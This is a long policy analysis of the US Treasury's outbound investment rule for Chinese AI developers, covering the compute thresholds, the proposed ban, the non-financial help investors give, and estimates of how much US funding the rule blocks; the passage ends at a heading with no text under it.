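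Whether the rule allows an investment can depend on factors other than training compute. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so investments in it that would otherwise only require notification are prohibited. But Americans can buy the shares Zhipu sold to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, because the rule makes an exception for listed securities.

Almost any Chinese company that trains a competitive language model from scratch will exceed the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. GPT-3 exceeded it in 2020. The version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights can run on a good laptop, but training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 operations. The higher prohibition threshold did not bar investment in several leading developers on compute grounds. For general-purpose AI, the compute tests have therefore done more to gather information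 than to block investment.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute has advantages as a legal test. It is a single number that exists before anyone uses the model, and among models made in similar ways at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. It also separates a large laboratory from a small business that uses AI incidentally. But investors often cannot find out the number, and developers have found many ways to improve a model without using much more compute.

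Alibaba has said that Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model, has more than a trillion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many of the weights are active. Its training exceeded 10^25 operations only if that number is above about 46 billion, which an outsider cannot determine. A private investor could ask the company, but a company that needs the money has a reason to choose the most favourable way of counting.

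The computing power used to train a model can be counted in more than one way, partly because of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The rule refers only to a system "trained using" a quantity of computing power, which most naturally includes this stage. But producing the attempts also takes computing power, even when they are not used to adjust the weights, and a company might argue that producing them is not training. The formula with a six in it does not fit the process well under either interpretation.

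For some time the question had little practical effect. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1, roughly 5 per cent of what it took to train V3. In December 2025, the company said that the later stages of training V3.2 had cost more than 10 per cent as much as the initial training. If the later stages took a similar share for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its total would be at least 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just over the 10^25 threshold.

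The rule does not count the computing power used to run a model. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often does better if it writes more. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, so a model with 37 billion active weights needs about 7 × 10^15 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is less than a billionth of 10^25. A developer that can afford many chips can have its model generate more reasoning, or run many copies on the same problem, and get better results without changing the model's legal classification.

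Distillation weakens the test further, because the new model benefits from training that another company did. Training a model with 32.5 billion weights on ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold. DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of these was a Qwen2.5 model with 32.5 billion weights, which Alibaba had trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

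Such a model is far above the reporting threshold if Alibaba's training counts towards the total, and far below it if only the second company's added training does. The regulatory text does not settle which total applies. The phrase "any AI system that is trained using" the stated quantity seems to describe the finished system and all the training behind it, which favours the larger number. On that reading, a small start-up that adapts a large open-weight model to write advertising copy may be doing notifiable work. If only the added training counts, a company could build a strong model on someone else's and stay outside the compute tests.

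Treasury does not count a company as a developer merely because it adapts another firm's model for its own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is itself sensitive, such as military work or penetration testing. This excludes most ordinary businesses, but it remains unclear whether a company that sells a model it has adapted counts as a developer.

Even for models that a single company trains from the beginning, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a level that took 10^25 operations to reach when the rule came into force would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. Their range of five to fourteen months for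 the halving time puts the figure between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, and the pace may have changed since, but at any pace within that range the prohibition would by now miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

Treasury foresaw some of this, and a note in the rule commits it to reviewing the compute figures periodically. It has proposed a simpler change than lowering the prohibition threshold to 10^24 or even 10^23.

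### The proposed ban on any AI system

The proposed flat ban on investing in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system" (SI system) would replace the purpose tests and all three compute thresholds. Rhodium Group reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. On that reading, the ban would cover all AI for robot control, ending the uncertainty about it. Investments in AI for hacking would move from notifiable to prohibited, regardless of the intended customer.

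The COINS Act left Treasury room to cover every AI system. Pillsbury's *COINS Act Chart* lists "prohibited technology" and "notifiable technology" under separate headings, and *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* reports that the Act authorises the Treasury Secretary to set "technical parameters" for both. An opponent of the ban might object that a rule covering every AI system sets no parameter. Treasury could answer that the power to set a threshold includes the power to set it at zero. It is too early to know whether anyone will raise the objection.

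Law firms differ on how large the change is. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* describes "modest changes" to the technologies covered, while WilmerHale calls the AI provision "significantly more restrictive" than the present one. Both descriptions are defensible. The present rule already covers AI, and its reporting threshold already brings in most serious developers of language models. US investments in those developers, which now have to be reported, would be banned. The ban would also cover investments in Chinese companies with small models and innocent purposes, which are outside the present rule.

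Rhodium Group attributes the decision to the speed of the technology, which means that no single benchmark can keep separating advanced models from the rest. The weaknesses of training compute as a benchmark support this explanation. A flat ban would also spare investors from finding out how many tokens a model trained on or what its developer privately intends. It would remove the incentive to keep a model just below a threshold or to describe a military product as civilian. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended the proposal more broadly, telling the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If so, there is less reason to distinguish among the systems that the capital funds.

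That argument is strongest for companies that train large general-purpose models, and a much lower threshold would cover nearly all of those. A prohibition at 10^23 operations, combined with the existing purpose tests and a clear statement that the training of any underlying model counts, would cover every developer in the table above. It would also stay effective longer than the present prohibition, because models just below 10^23 are already weak. It would still miss some small models made by distillation, and Americans could still invest in the recipe company. Investors would still need to ask about compute, though the answer would usually be obvious.

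Without thresholds, the definition of an AI system alone determines which companies the ban covers. That makes the US-China Business Council's 2024 objection much more serious. If a product counts as an AI system because it runs partly on a model, the ban could apply to investment in a games studio whose characters use a chatbot, or in a bank with its own fraud detector. A growing share of all software will meet that description. Investors would have to ask whether a company developed its AI or bought it, instead of whether the AI is advanced or dangerous, and that may be no easier to answer. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that the rule would require "more substantial compliance programs".

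The government would also lose a regular source of information about the market. From reports on notifiable deals, Treasury learns which Chinese AI companies Americans are backing, on what terms and for what stated reasons. If all such deals were banned, it would receive reports only of violations and of deals that investors learned too late were covered. It would lose this information just as the prohibition was extended to the companies it knows least about.

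For the largest Chinese developers, the flat ban is easier to defend than a threshold of 10^25 operations, because several of them have trained models just below that level. To justify covering the many companies that use a modest model in an ordinary product, Treasury would need a reason that does not depend on how capable their AI is. The final rule could still narrow the definition, and other agencies may be interested in Treasury's decision. Rhodium Group is watching whether the Commerce Department will also drop compute measures from its export controls on AI.

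## What US investors give besides money

China has plenty of capital of its own, so a rule that kept out only dollars might simply lead Chinese developers to raise the same sums at home. The U.S. Department of the Treasury argues that American investors also bring "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed, and it names five:

- greater standing and prominence
- help with management
- access to networks of investors and skilled people
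- access to markets
- easier access to further financing

Treasury gave no figures or cases when it listed these benefits in the background to the final rule, but it relied on them in settling several of the rule's details. For instance, the rule treats a company outside China as Chinese if Chinese persons own half of it, partly because the benefits an American investor brings to the company could reach those owners. Treasury repeats the argument in its 2026 proposal.

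### Where know-how comes in

Treasury's list does not include technical know-how. "Managerial assistance" might cover some of it, but advice on running a sales team is very different from advice on keeping a training run stable across thousands of chips. Talent networks come closer to covering it, because an engineer who joins a company brings what they learned elsewhere.

There may be a legal reason for caution. One commenter on the 2024 draft rule objected that it would in practice regulate access to expertise and professional contacts. The commenter argued that such access is information sharing, which the emergency-powers law behind the rule does not allow the government to prohibit unless espionage or export control laws apply. The Treasury Department replied that the rule regulates only transactions, and that giving someone access to expertise or contacts is not a covered transaction.

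The rule therefore reduces this kind of help only if Americans are unlikely to offer much of it without a stake in the result. That seems a fair assumption about venture capitalists, who make their money when the company's value rises. According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury could later use the COINS Act to add other kinds of transaction that contribute to a country of concern's military or cyber capabilities, after consulting Congress and the public.

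Congress was mainly responsible for bringing know-how into the debate. The Congressional Research Service's examples of American investment in China include research centres, factories and joint ventures. An American company may contribute its own engineers and designs to such projects, while a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young private companies, usually has no designs to contribute.

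*The CCP's Investors* (2024), a bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), lists "knowledge transfer" among the things that American venture firms gave Chinese companies over several decades. Congress used narrower language in the COINS Act, which refers to preventing countries of concern from exploiting "U.S. capital".

### How investors deliver the benefits

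The investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP is also the best public source on how American funds helped Chinese companies. In July 2023 the committee began examining GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International because investment data placed them among the leading American venture investors in Chinese AI. The final report also covers Sequoia Capital. All five firms supplied information, and senior executives at several gave interviews.

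Investors often help with management through a seat on the board, where directors approve budgets, choose the chief executive and read reports that outsiders never see. Lip-Bu Tan, the founder of Walden, sat on the board of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from 2001 to 2018. He was also a director of AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment, and has said that he advised it on strategy, business planning and building a team. Funds sometimes also train the companies they back, as GGV did through a finance programme it ran with Tsinghua University. Much of the help is less formal. One GGV partner described himself to the committee as "a part time therapist" who counsels founders through decisions such as lay-offs.

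Investors also help with hiring. A start-up may have no recruiting staff and few contacts outside its founders' field, while a fund that has backed a hundred companies knows which managers have done the job before. Walden told the committee that it often helps its companies identify talent, and GGV has a team that helps its companies with recruiting, marketing and business development.

Investors' introductions can help start-ups enter foreign markets. One Chinese company backed by GGV said the firm's American partners took start-ups to Silicon Valley and introduced them to people there. Investors can also provide political help. After the US government began investigating the video app TikTok in 2020, Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would let it keep operating. Sequoia was a major investor in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

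A well-known backer gives a start-up standing, which makes its next round of fundraising easier even if the backer does nothing more. New investors cannot easily judge whether a start-up's technology works, but they can see that an experienced fund has examined the company and risked its own money. The backer can also make introductions, as Tan did when he brought AMEC new shareholders. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites research finding that companies with foreign venture backing are more likely to list abroad and to work with prestigious banks, law firms and accountants. This is weak evidence that foreign backing causes these outcomes, since foreign funds may prefer companies that were already planning to list abroad.

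### What the committee documented and what it inferred

The committee documented board seats, training, introductions and help with hiring, often in the firms' own words. It had far less evidence of how much any of this changed what the Chinese companies could build. For example, it wrote that their board seats put Walden's partners in a position to provide "subject-matter expertise", which means only that they could have provided it. Its chapter on intangible support does not identify a design, a piece of code or a technical method that a fund passed on. The closest it comes is noting that Chinese-language descriptions of Walden's activities credit the firm with assisting in "technology transfer", with no technology named.

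In AMEC's case, the expertise came from its founder, Gerald Yin, and Walden and Qualcomm Ventures supplied money that helped him use it. Yin had spent much of his career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American companies that specialise in the same etching technology as AMEC. American semiconductor companies later sued AMEC, alleging patent infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets. Staff of four of the five firms also took part in a start-up competition run by the venture arm of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme for attracting experts from abroad. Taking part does not amount to transferring technology, but it suggests that the funds and the state were looking for the same people.

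The investigation is a limited guide to AI developers today. The committee looked for companies with links to the Chinese military or to human rights abuses, so its cases are not representative. Its most detailed examples of management help come from chipmaking, and some are more than twenty years old. On the other hand, the committee's information was incomplete. GSR at first refused to give any information about its investments in Chinese currency, and another firm told the committee that its staff in China were "scared to death" of the consequences of cooperating.

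Two of the firms, Sequoia and GGV, announced in 2023 that they would separate their Chinese businesses, and Sequoia's became an independent firm called HongShan. The committee thought the separations would probably reduce the flow of American technological and managerial expertise to China. It was less confident that they would reduce the flow of money, because American pension funds, endowments and other institutions could still invest in HongShan's funds.

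### Evidence that venture investors make a difference

Successful start-ups often have venture capital behind them, which may be because investors help them or only because investors choose well. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, separates the two explanations by studying new airline routes. A new route that shortens the journey between an investor and a company it has already backed makes the company easier to visit but can't affect the earlier decision to invest. If the company then does better, the investor's attention is the likely cause.

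Their data covered 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. For 1,131 pairs of investor and company, a new route shortened the round trip by an average of 126 minutes. The economists compared these pairs with pairs that had no new route, and controlled for booms in either city, which might have attracted both airlines and inventors. After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1 per cent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 per cent more citations from later ones. The probability of going public rose by 1.0 per cent. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90 per cent agreed that they would visit a company more often if a direct flight became available.

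Shortening the lead investor's journey made much more difference than shortening the journeys of other investors in the same deal. Lead investors usually take the most active part in a company, so this fits Treasury's view that an investor's involvement can matter as well as the money.

An investor may also connect the companies it backs. In *Venture Capital and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, González-Uribe (2012) studied 2,336 patents that 752 American companies had applied for at least two years before a venture capitalist first backed them, so the investor could have had no part in the inventions. In preliminary results, the likelihood of a later patent citing one of them rose by 18.9 per cent after the investment, relative to similar patents. To check that investors were not simply buying in just before an invention became popular, she used changes in the size of state pension funds, which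 affect how much money local venture capitalists have to spend, and the effect remained.

Some of the increase seemed to come from companies that shared an investor, and to follow inventors who moved between them, though she called this evidence suggestive. Citations from unconnected companies also rose, which she took as a sign that an investor's backing certifies the value of a company's work to outsiders. This is close to what Treasury means by "standing."

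González-Uribe (2020) measured exchanges between companies directly in the later study, *Exchanges of innovation resources inside venture capital portfolios*. After a company joined an investor's portfolio, several indicators of its exchanges with other companies in the portfolio rose by an average of 60 per cent, compared with its exchanges with similar companies outside. She identified three ways this happens: entrepreneurs sell a research unit to another company in the portfolio, start a new venture within the portfolio, or reuse assets from an old one. In each case people or property move openly, so the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often investors pass on secrets.

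### How far this applies to Chinese AI developers

All of these results come from American companies. Distance, language and law make it harder for an investor in California to help a company in Beijing. American firms dealt with this by opening offices in China. About half of GGV's partners were reportedly based there by 2014, and the people visiting the start-ups were probably often local. After the separations of 2023, much of their experience probably stayed with the Chinese successor firms.

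Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI. González-Uribe's 2012 sample contained relatively few software and internet companies, which tend to keep their ideas secret. A language model developer may never patent its most valuable discoveries, or may publish them in a paper that others can read without an investor's help.

Bernstein and colleagues measured the effect of making it slightly easier for investors to visit. The effect of having an active investor at all could be much larger than 3 per cent. But under the rule, a Chinese developer can still have Chinese or other foreign investors, who may also sit on boards and recruit managers. Estimating what the rule takes away would require comparing American investors with their likely replacements, which neither Bernstein and colleagues nor González-Uribe did.

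Knowledge can also flow from foreign companies to the United States, which American officials would welcome. In *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*, Qiu studied foreign companies that received their first American venture investment between 2000 and 2017. After the investment, American inventors became more likely to cite patents that the companies already held. The chance of a citation in a given year rose by 3.5 percentage points, from about 19 per cent, while citations from third countries did not change.

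The gain went mostly to American companies close to the investor through earlier joint deals, and those companies later filed about 10 per cent more patents. Qiu looked only at knowledge returning to the United States, not the opposite flow, and did not single out China. Still, the study suggests that a ban on investing in Chinese AI deprives American companies of some knowledge. The loss may be modest for language models, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights and descriptions of their methods.

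### What an investor in an American developer can see

US investors could affect weight security mainly by carrying to China what they learn from American developers. Most learn little about the technology. A large shareholder in a private company usually receives regular accounts and a budget, and may have the right to inspect the books and question managers. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, publishes a template contract for investments of this kind that lets the company withhold trade secrets.

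A director sees more than an ordinary shareholder, including board papers that might cover an AI developer's product plans, the cost of the next training run, how a new model compares with its rivals and what a security review has found. These papers rarely need to include source code, and a director has no use for model weights. Some cloud companies are an important exception because they both invest in AI developers and run the models on their own machines. But their technical access comes from the hosting contract, and they would need it even if they owned no shares.

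Some of what a director hears could still help a rival. If an American developer had spent $50 million on a training method and then dropped it, a competitor who knew this could avoid the same mistake. A list of unrepaired security weaknesses would be more dangerous because an intruder could use it to decide where to start. The intruder would still have to break in and copy the weights before the developer repaired the weaknesses.

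An investor with stakes in both countries might have a reason to pass such things on. Sequoia, for example, bought shares in OpenAI in 2021, when Neil Shen, who led its Chinese business, sat on the board of ByteDance, which now trains its own language models. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Sequoia's American and Chinese businesses shared profits, networks and some office functions until they separated. No leak of OpenAI's methods through Sequoia is publicly known.

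Research suggests that investors who own competing companies have an incentive to favour some over others. Pahnke, Kim and colleagues argue in *Bankers or Brokers?* that venture capitalists steer favoured companies towards particular knowledge. In *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, Leccese (2025) models an investor who owns two rivals and can help both, favour one or close one down. The investor tends to gain more by favouring the stronger company if the two compete fiercely.

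Leccese studied data on technology start-ups from 2008 to 2021 and found that companies did worse after their investor backed a competitor. The competitors backed later raised at least 48 per cent more venture capital than start-ups that shared no investor with a rival. Part of that difference is because investors choose better companies the second time. Leccese measured funding and survival rather than leaks of information.

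Leaks are hard to prove even within one country. Leccese mentions Alarm.com, an American home-security company that sued its investor ABS Capital Partners for misusing confidential information after ABS invested in a competitor. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2018. Alarm.com's contract had allowed ABS to invest in competitors, and the court found that the complaint gave too little reason to think ABS had used any secrets. An American AI developer that suspected a shared investor of helping a Chinese rival would face the same difficulty, and much of the evidence would be in China.

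The outbound investment rule makes it less common for one investor to own part of both an American and a Chinese developer, because it stops Americans from acquiring some new stakes in Chinese developers. The proposed ban would stop most of the rest. But the rule does not require anyone to sell shares bought before 2025, and a European or Gulf fund that no American controls may still invest in both. The committee was also concerned that HongShan and GGV's Asian successor might invest more in Silicon Valley start-ups and so acquire new American technology. CFIUS handles such inbound investments. A developer can reduce the risk from any shared investor by keeping technical and security details out of the papers it sends to shareholders, and by asking directors to leave the room when they have a conflict of interest.

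### Why passive holdings are exempt

If the harm comes from money and help together, an investor who gives no help is less of a concern. Someone who buys a few listed shares through a broker does not recruit engineers for the company or introduce it to customers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury applied this reasoning when it narrowed the final rule for asset managers, saying that some routine cross-border financial activity was unlikely to transfer intangible benefits along with capital. Investors who obtain extra rights lose the exceptions for the same reason.

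The theory does not fit the rule perfectly. An American who buys 1 per cent of a private developer and never speaks to its managers may still be making a prohibited investment. Treasury could reply that even a silent investor gives a private company standing, but a famous fund may also give a company standing by buying a large block of its listed shares, which the rule generally allows.

A second difficulty is that a passive investor's money buys as many chips as an active investor's, at least when it goes to the company rather than to another shareholder. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether the exceptions might allow Americans to contribute to China's development of technology with both civilian and military uses. The exceptions make sense only if American help, rather than capital, is the main problem, and in that case the rule's effect depends heavily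 on Chinese developers still needing that help.

### Whether Chinese developers still need the help

Chinese firms probably need this help less than they once did. The House Select Committee itself quotes a 2021 study by Anton Malkin, which found that foreign funds had supplied the original expertise and capital for Chinese venture investing, but that funds in Chinese currency by then held the vast majority of the money. The investors who learned the business at American firms are still working in China. The committee concedes of past investment that "this bell cannot be unrung," and American partners who withdraw now cannot take back what they taught.

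The leading Chinese AI developers have sources of support besides US investors. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with backing from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder had co-founded. Alibaba and ByteDance have thousands of engineers and their own cloud businesses, and they do not need a venture capitalist's advice on hiring executives. Chinese developers' main shortage is advanced chips, which US export controls restrict and an investor's contacts cannot lawfully supply.

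The objection is weaker for young companies that want customers abroad. Walden told the committee that investors in early-stage companies are often expected to give advice as well as capital. A Chinese fund can provide most of that advice, but it may have fewer contacts among American and European buyers, and its name may reassure them less. It is not public whether Benchmark's name or contacts helped Manus attract Meta as a buyer, but a start-up that wants foreign customers or a foreign buyer has more use for such help than DeepSeek does.

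## How much US money the rule keeps out of Chinese AI

American investors took part in about one in six funding deals for Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, according to a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study was published in February 2023, six months before the executive order behind the rule. Much of that investment had already stopped by the time the rule took effect in January 2025, so it is hard to tell how much the rule itself keeps out.

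### American investors before the rule

CSET used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, to examine 2,299 deals for Chinese AI companies. Of these, 401, or 17 per cent, included at least one American investor. These deals involved 167 American investors and 251 Chinese companies. About nine in ten were at venture capital stages, when companies are young.

The American share looks much larger by value. The 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised over the period. But several investors usually share a funding round, and Crunchbase does not record how much each contributed, as CSET explains in a separate study of Chinese investment abroad. If an American fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supply the rest, the whole $100 million counts toward the American total.

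The $40.2 billion is therefore an upper limit, and the actual American contribution is unknown. Americans supplied about 12 per cent of all funding if they provided a third of the money in those rounds, and about 18 per cent if they provided half. The average deal with an American investor was worth about $100 million, compared with $37 million for deals without one. Large rounds tend to have many investors, so the American contribution was probably well below $40.2 billion.

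### The decline before January 2025

The steepest recorded fall came more than five years before the rule. American venture investment in Chinese start-ups of all kinds dropped from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Rhodium Group figures reported in Park's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. Rhodium attributed the drop to a cooler market for Chinese technology as well as to political uncertainty and policy.

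Americans supplied more than 20 per cent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018 but less than 2 per cent by early 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025), which uses data from the research company Dealroom. The rule was in force for only the last few months of that period. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports a similar fall for funds that raise their money in dollars, from nearly 14 per cent of the money raised by Chinese venture funds in 2021 to barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

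The most recent figures for AI alone come from the data company PitchBook. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) puts venture investment in Chinese AI at $23.3 billion in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2025. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9 to 10 per cent of the value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, 3.7 per cent in 2023 and 7.1 per cent in 2025. The foreign share therefore rose between 2023, the year of the executive order, and 2025, the rule's first year in force.

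The 2025 share comes to about $750 million. American investors must have supplied less than that in the deals PitchBook recorded, because the figure also includes money from other foreign investors and from Chinese investors in the same rounds. In the first 15 weeks of 2026, the foreign-backed share rose to 21.6 per cent, or about $2 billion, but this came from only about eight deals, so one or two large rounds could account for most of the increase.

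The levels in these sources are not comparable. For overlapping years, CSET's share for deals with American investors is about four times PitchBook's share for deals with any foreign investor, possibly because a database can count the Chinese arm of an American firm, such as the former Sequoia China, as either American or Chinese. The databases may also define AI companies differently. The largest deal PitchBook classed as Chinese AI in 2024 was a $1.5 billion round for AVATR, which makes electric cars. The trend within each series is more reliable than its level, and every series fell well before 2025.

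### What the notifications reveal

In 2023 CSET wrote that the US government could not effectively monitor American investment in Chinese AI, and recommended a pilot programme to collect data. The duty to report notifiable deals now provides some of that data. In its 2026 proposal, the U.S. Department of the Treasury reports receiving about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. They cover semiconductors as well as AI, and Treasury does not separate the two or give the value of the deals. Those who filed included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs.

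Treasury received less than a fifth of the notifications it had expected. US Treasury's *1505-0282 Outbound PRA Supporting Statement (Final Rule)* forecast in 2024 that about 180 investors a year would file. It allowed 50 to 90 hours for each notification and 15,900 to 28,620 hours in total, which implies 318 notifications a year at either end of the range, or about 556 over 21 months.

The rule did not necessarily prevent the missing 450 or so investments. Treasury had little data and may have overestimated the market. Some investors may have bought listed shares instead, which need no report. Others may have broken the rule, as Amidi did by not reporting its $92,478 stake in Noematrix. Treasury writes that it has been monitoring unreported or potentially prohibited investments, but does not say how many.

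The count also leaves out the deals that investors dropped or never pursued, which matter most for measuring the rule's effect. An investor who drops a deal after learning that it is prohibited has nothing to file, and neither does a fund that stopped looking at Chinese AI companies in 2023. Reported deals are also hard to count, because two Americans who join the same round may each have to file, and convertible debt can produce two notifications for one investment.

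The cost of reporting may also put off small investors. At the hourly rates in Treasury's forecast, the checks and paperwork for one notification cost between about $11,000 and $26,000. That would be 12 to 28 per cent of a stake the size of Amidi's, but no more than about 0.05 per cent of a $50 million stake.

### Who pays for the leading developers

DeepSeek long relied on High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and so had no American backers to lose. In June 2026 it closed a round of more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes this as the company's first outside funding. Much of the money came from the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Leading the round tightened his hold on the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The main outside backers were Tencent, the internet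 company, and CATL, the battery maker.

A second round followed within months. Company filings described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. The filings do not give the amount raised, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. That is plausible, because the new investors' 17.3 per cent stake is worth about the same at that valuation. Tencent and CATL each supplied about 9.6 per cent of the round, or roughly $1.5 billion. The state-owned operator China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 per cent.

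Yicai Global names no American firms among the investors. Its list includes investment firms such as IDG Capital and Boyu Capital, but the filings do not show whose money those firms manage. An American pension fund that committed money to a Chinese fund before 2025 could still have a small indirect stake, because the rule lets investors honour such commitments.

Together the two rounds brought in about $23 billion, roughly twice what PitchBook recorded for all of Chinese AI in 2025. DeepSeek raised its target for the second round from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan because of strong demand, so the absence of American investors has not left it short of money.

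Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models with income from their other businesses. They and other large companies also invest in smaller developers. Tencent, Meituan and NetEase, for example, have invested in DeepSeek.

The Chinese state has become a much larger investor in AI. It took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, by Tng and George's count. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) national AI fund for young companies. A broader venture fund of 100 billion yuan followed within a year. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024, when private fundraising was at its weakest in almost a decade. Investors in DeepSeek's second funding round included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind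 DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

Gulf investors are another possible source of money. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco venture fund, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for the language model developer Zhipu. PitchBook's published figures combine Gulf money with all other foreign capital, so it is difficult to say how much more has followed.

### The Hong Kong listings

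Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax found another source of money in January 2026, when both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. Zhipu raised $558.7 million on 8 January, and MiniMax raised $619 million the next day. Two Chinese makers of AI chips, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, also listed there, and the four companies raised a total of $2.4 billion within eight days.

Because the rule makes an exception for listed shares, Americans can buy Zhipu's stock on the exchange. Purchases from other shareholders give the company no new money, but they tend to push up the share price, which lets the company raise the same sum later by issuing fewer shares. Early backers can also sell their shares and invest the proceeds in other start-ups.

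The exception also covers follow-on offerings, which would send American money directly to Zhipu. It is less clear whether it covers an initial offering, because investors commit to buy before the shares begin trading.

The exception therefore limits how much capital the rule can keep out. The rule applies mostly to private companies, and a successful developer can go public. There is little sign that Zhipu and MiniMax listed to reach American buyers. Tng and George attribute the cluster of listings to faster approvals in Hong Kong, political pressure that steered Chinese companies away from New York, and a recovery in share prices. Since the proposed rule would keep the exception, even the flat ban would leave this source of money largely open.

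### A rough estimate of the loss

A simple formula helps to show what the answer depends on. Let s be the share of funding that American investors would have supplied without the rule, and r the fraction of it that other investors replace. The net loss, as a share of all funding, is then:

net loss = s × (1 − r)

If Americans would have supplied 10 per cent of Chinese AI companies' funding and other investors replace half of that, the companies lose 5 per cent of their funding. The formula assumes that the rule stops all American investment. The proposed ban would come close to doing that for private companies, but the rule in force still allows notifiable deals, so the formula overstates its effect.

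The values of s in the table come from past data, but the values of r are assumptions because nobody has measured how much American money other investors replace.

| American share without the rule (s) | Loss if others replace none (r = 0) | Half (r = 0.5) | Nine-tenths (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the most Americans supplied in early 2025, all sectors (China Innovation Watch) | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
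| 10%, the peak for AI deals with any foreign investor, 2018–21 (Tng and George) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 20%, roughly what Americans supplied in 2017–18, all sectors (China Innovation Watch) | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 37%, the ceiling for AI deals with American investors, 2015–21 (CSET) | 37% | 18.5% | 3.7% |

The bottom row is unrealistic for the present because it counts all the money in shared rounds as American and describes a market that no longer exists. The top row is probably too low, because by early 2025 the rule was in force and investors had been preparing for it since 2023. A range of 2 to 10 per cent seems reasonable for s. If others replace between half and nine-tenths of that money, the loss is between 0.2 and 5 per cent.

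Estimating the loss in dollars requires a total for investment in Chinese AI. PitchBook puts the 2025 total at $10.5 billion, and OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts it at $13.9 billion. Based on those totals, the loss in 2025 was between $20 million and $730 million. The upper figure is less than a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek's second round.

Both assumptions could be wrong. Past shares may understate how much Americans would invest now, because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Chinese AI look far more promising than it had in 2023. Benchmark's investment in Manus shows that some American funds were interested. AI companies based in the United States attracted $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, fourteen times the Chinese total, so even a small shift of American investment towards China would have been large relative to that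 total.

The fraction of blocked US money that gets replaced surely varies between companies. For DeepSeek it must be close to 1, since investors were competing to invest. It may be much lower for an unknown start-up. It could exceed 1 if the Chinese government responds to US restrictions by spending more than they took away. Wang notes that the 60 billion yuan AI fund appeared days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

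Replacement money may also come on worse terms. Local officials often require companies to put some of the capital back into the local economy, and they want results before they move to their next posting in three to five years. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as listing by a set date. In about two-thirds of those cases the founder is personally liable. Such a founder may avoid a long research project that a more patient investor would have funded. The formula includes only the amount of money, so it leaves out the effect of these terms.

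### Other reasons American money left

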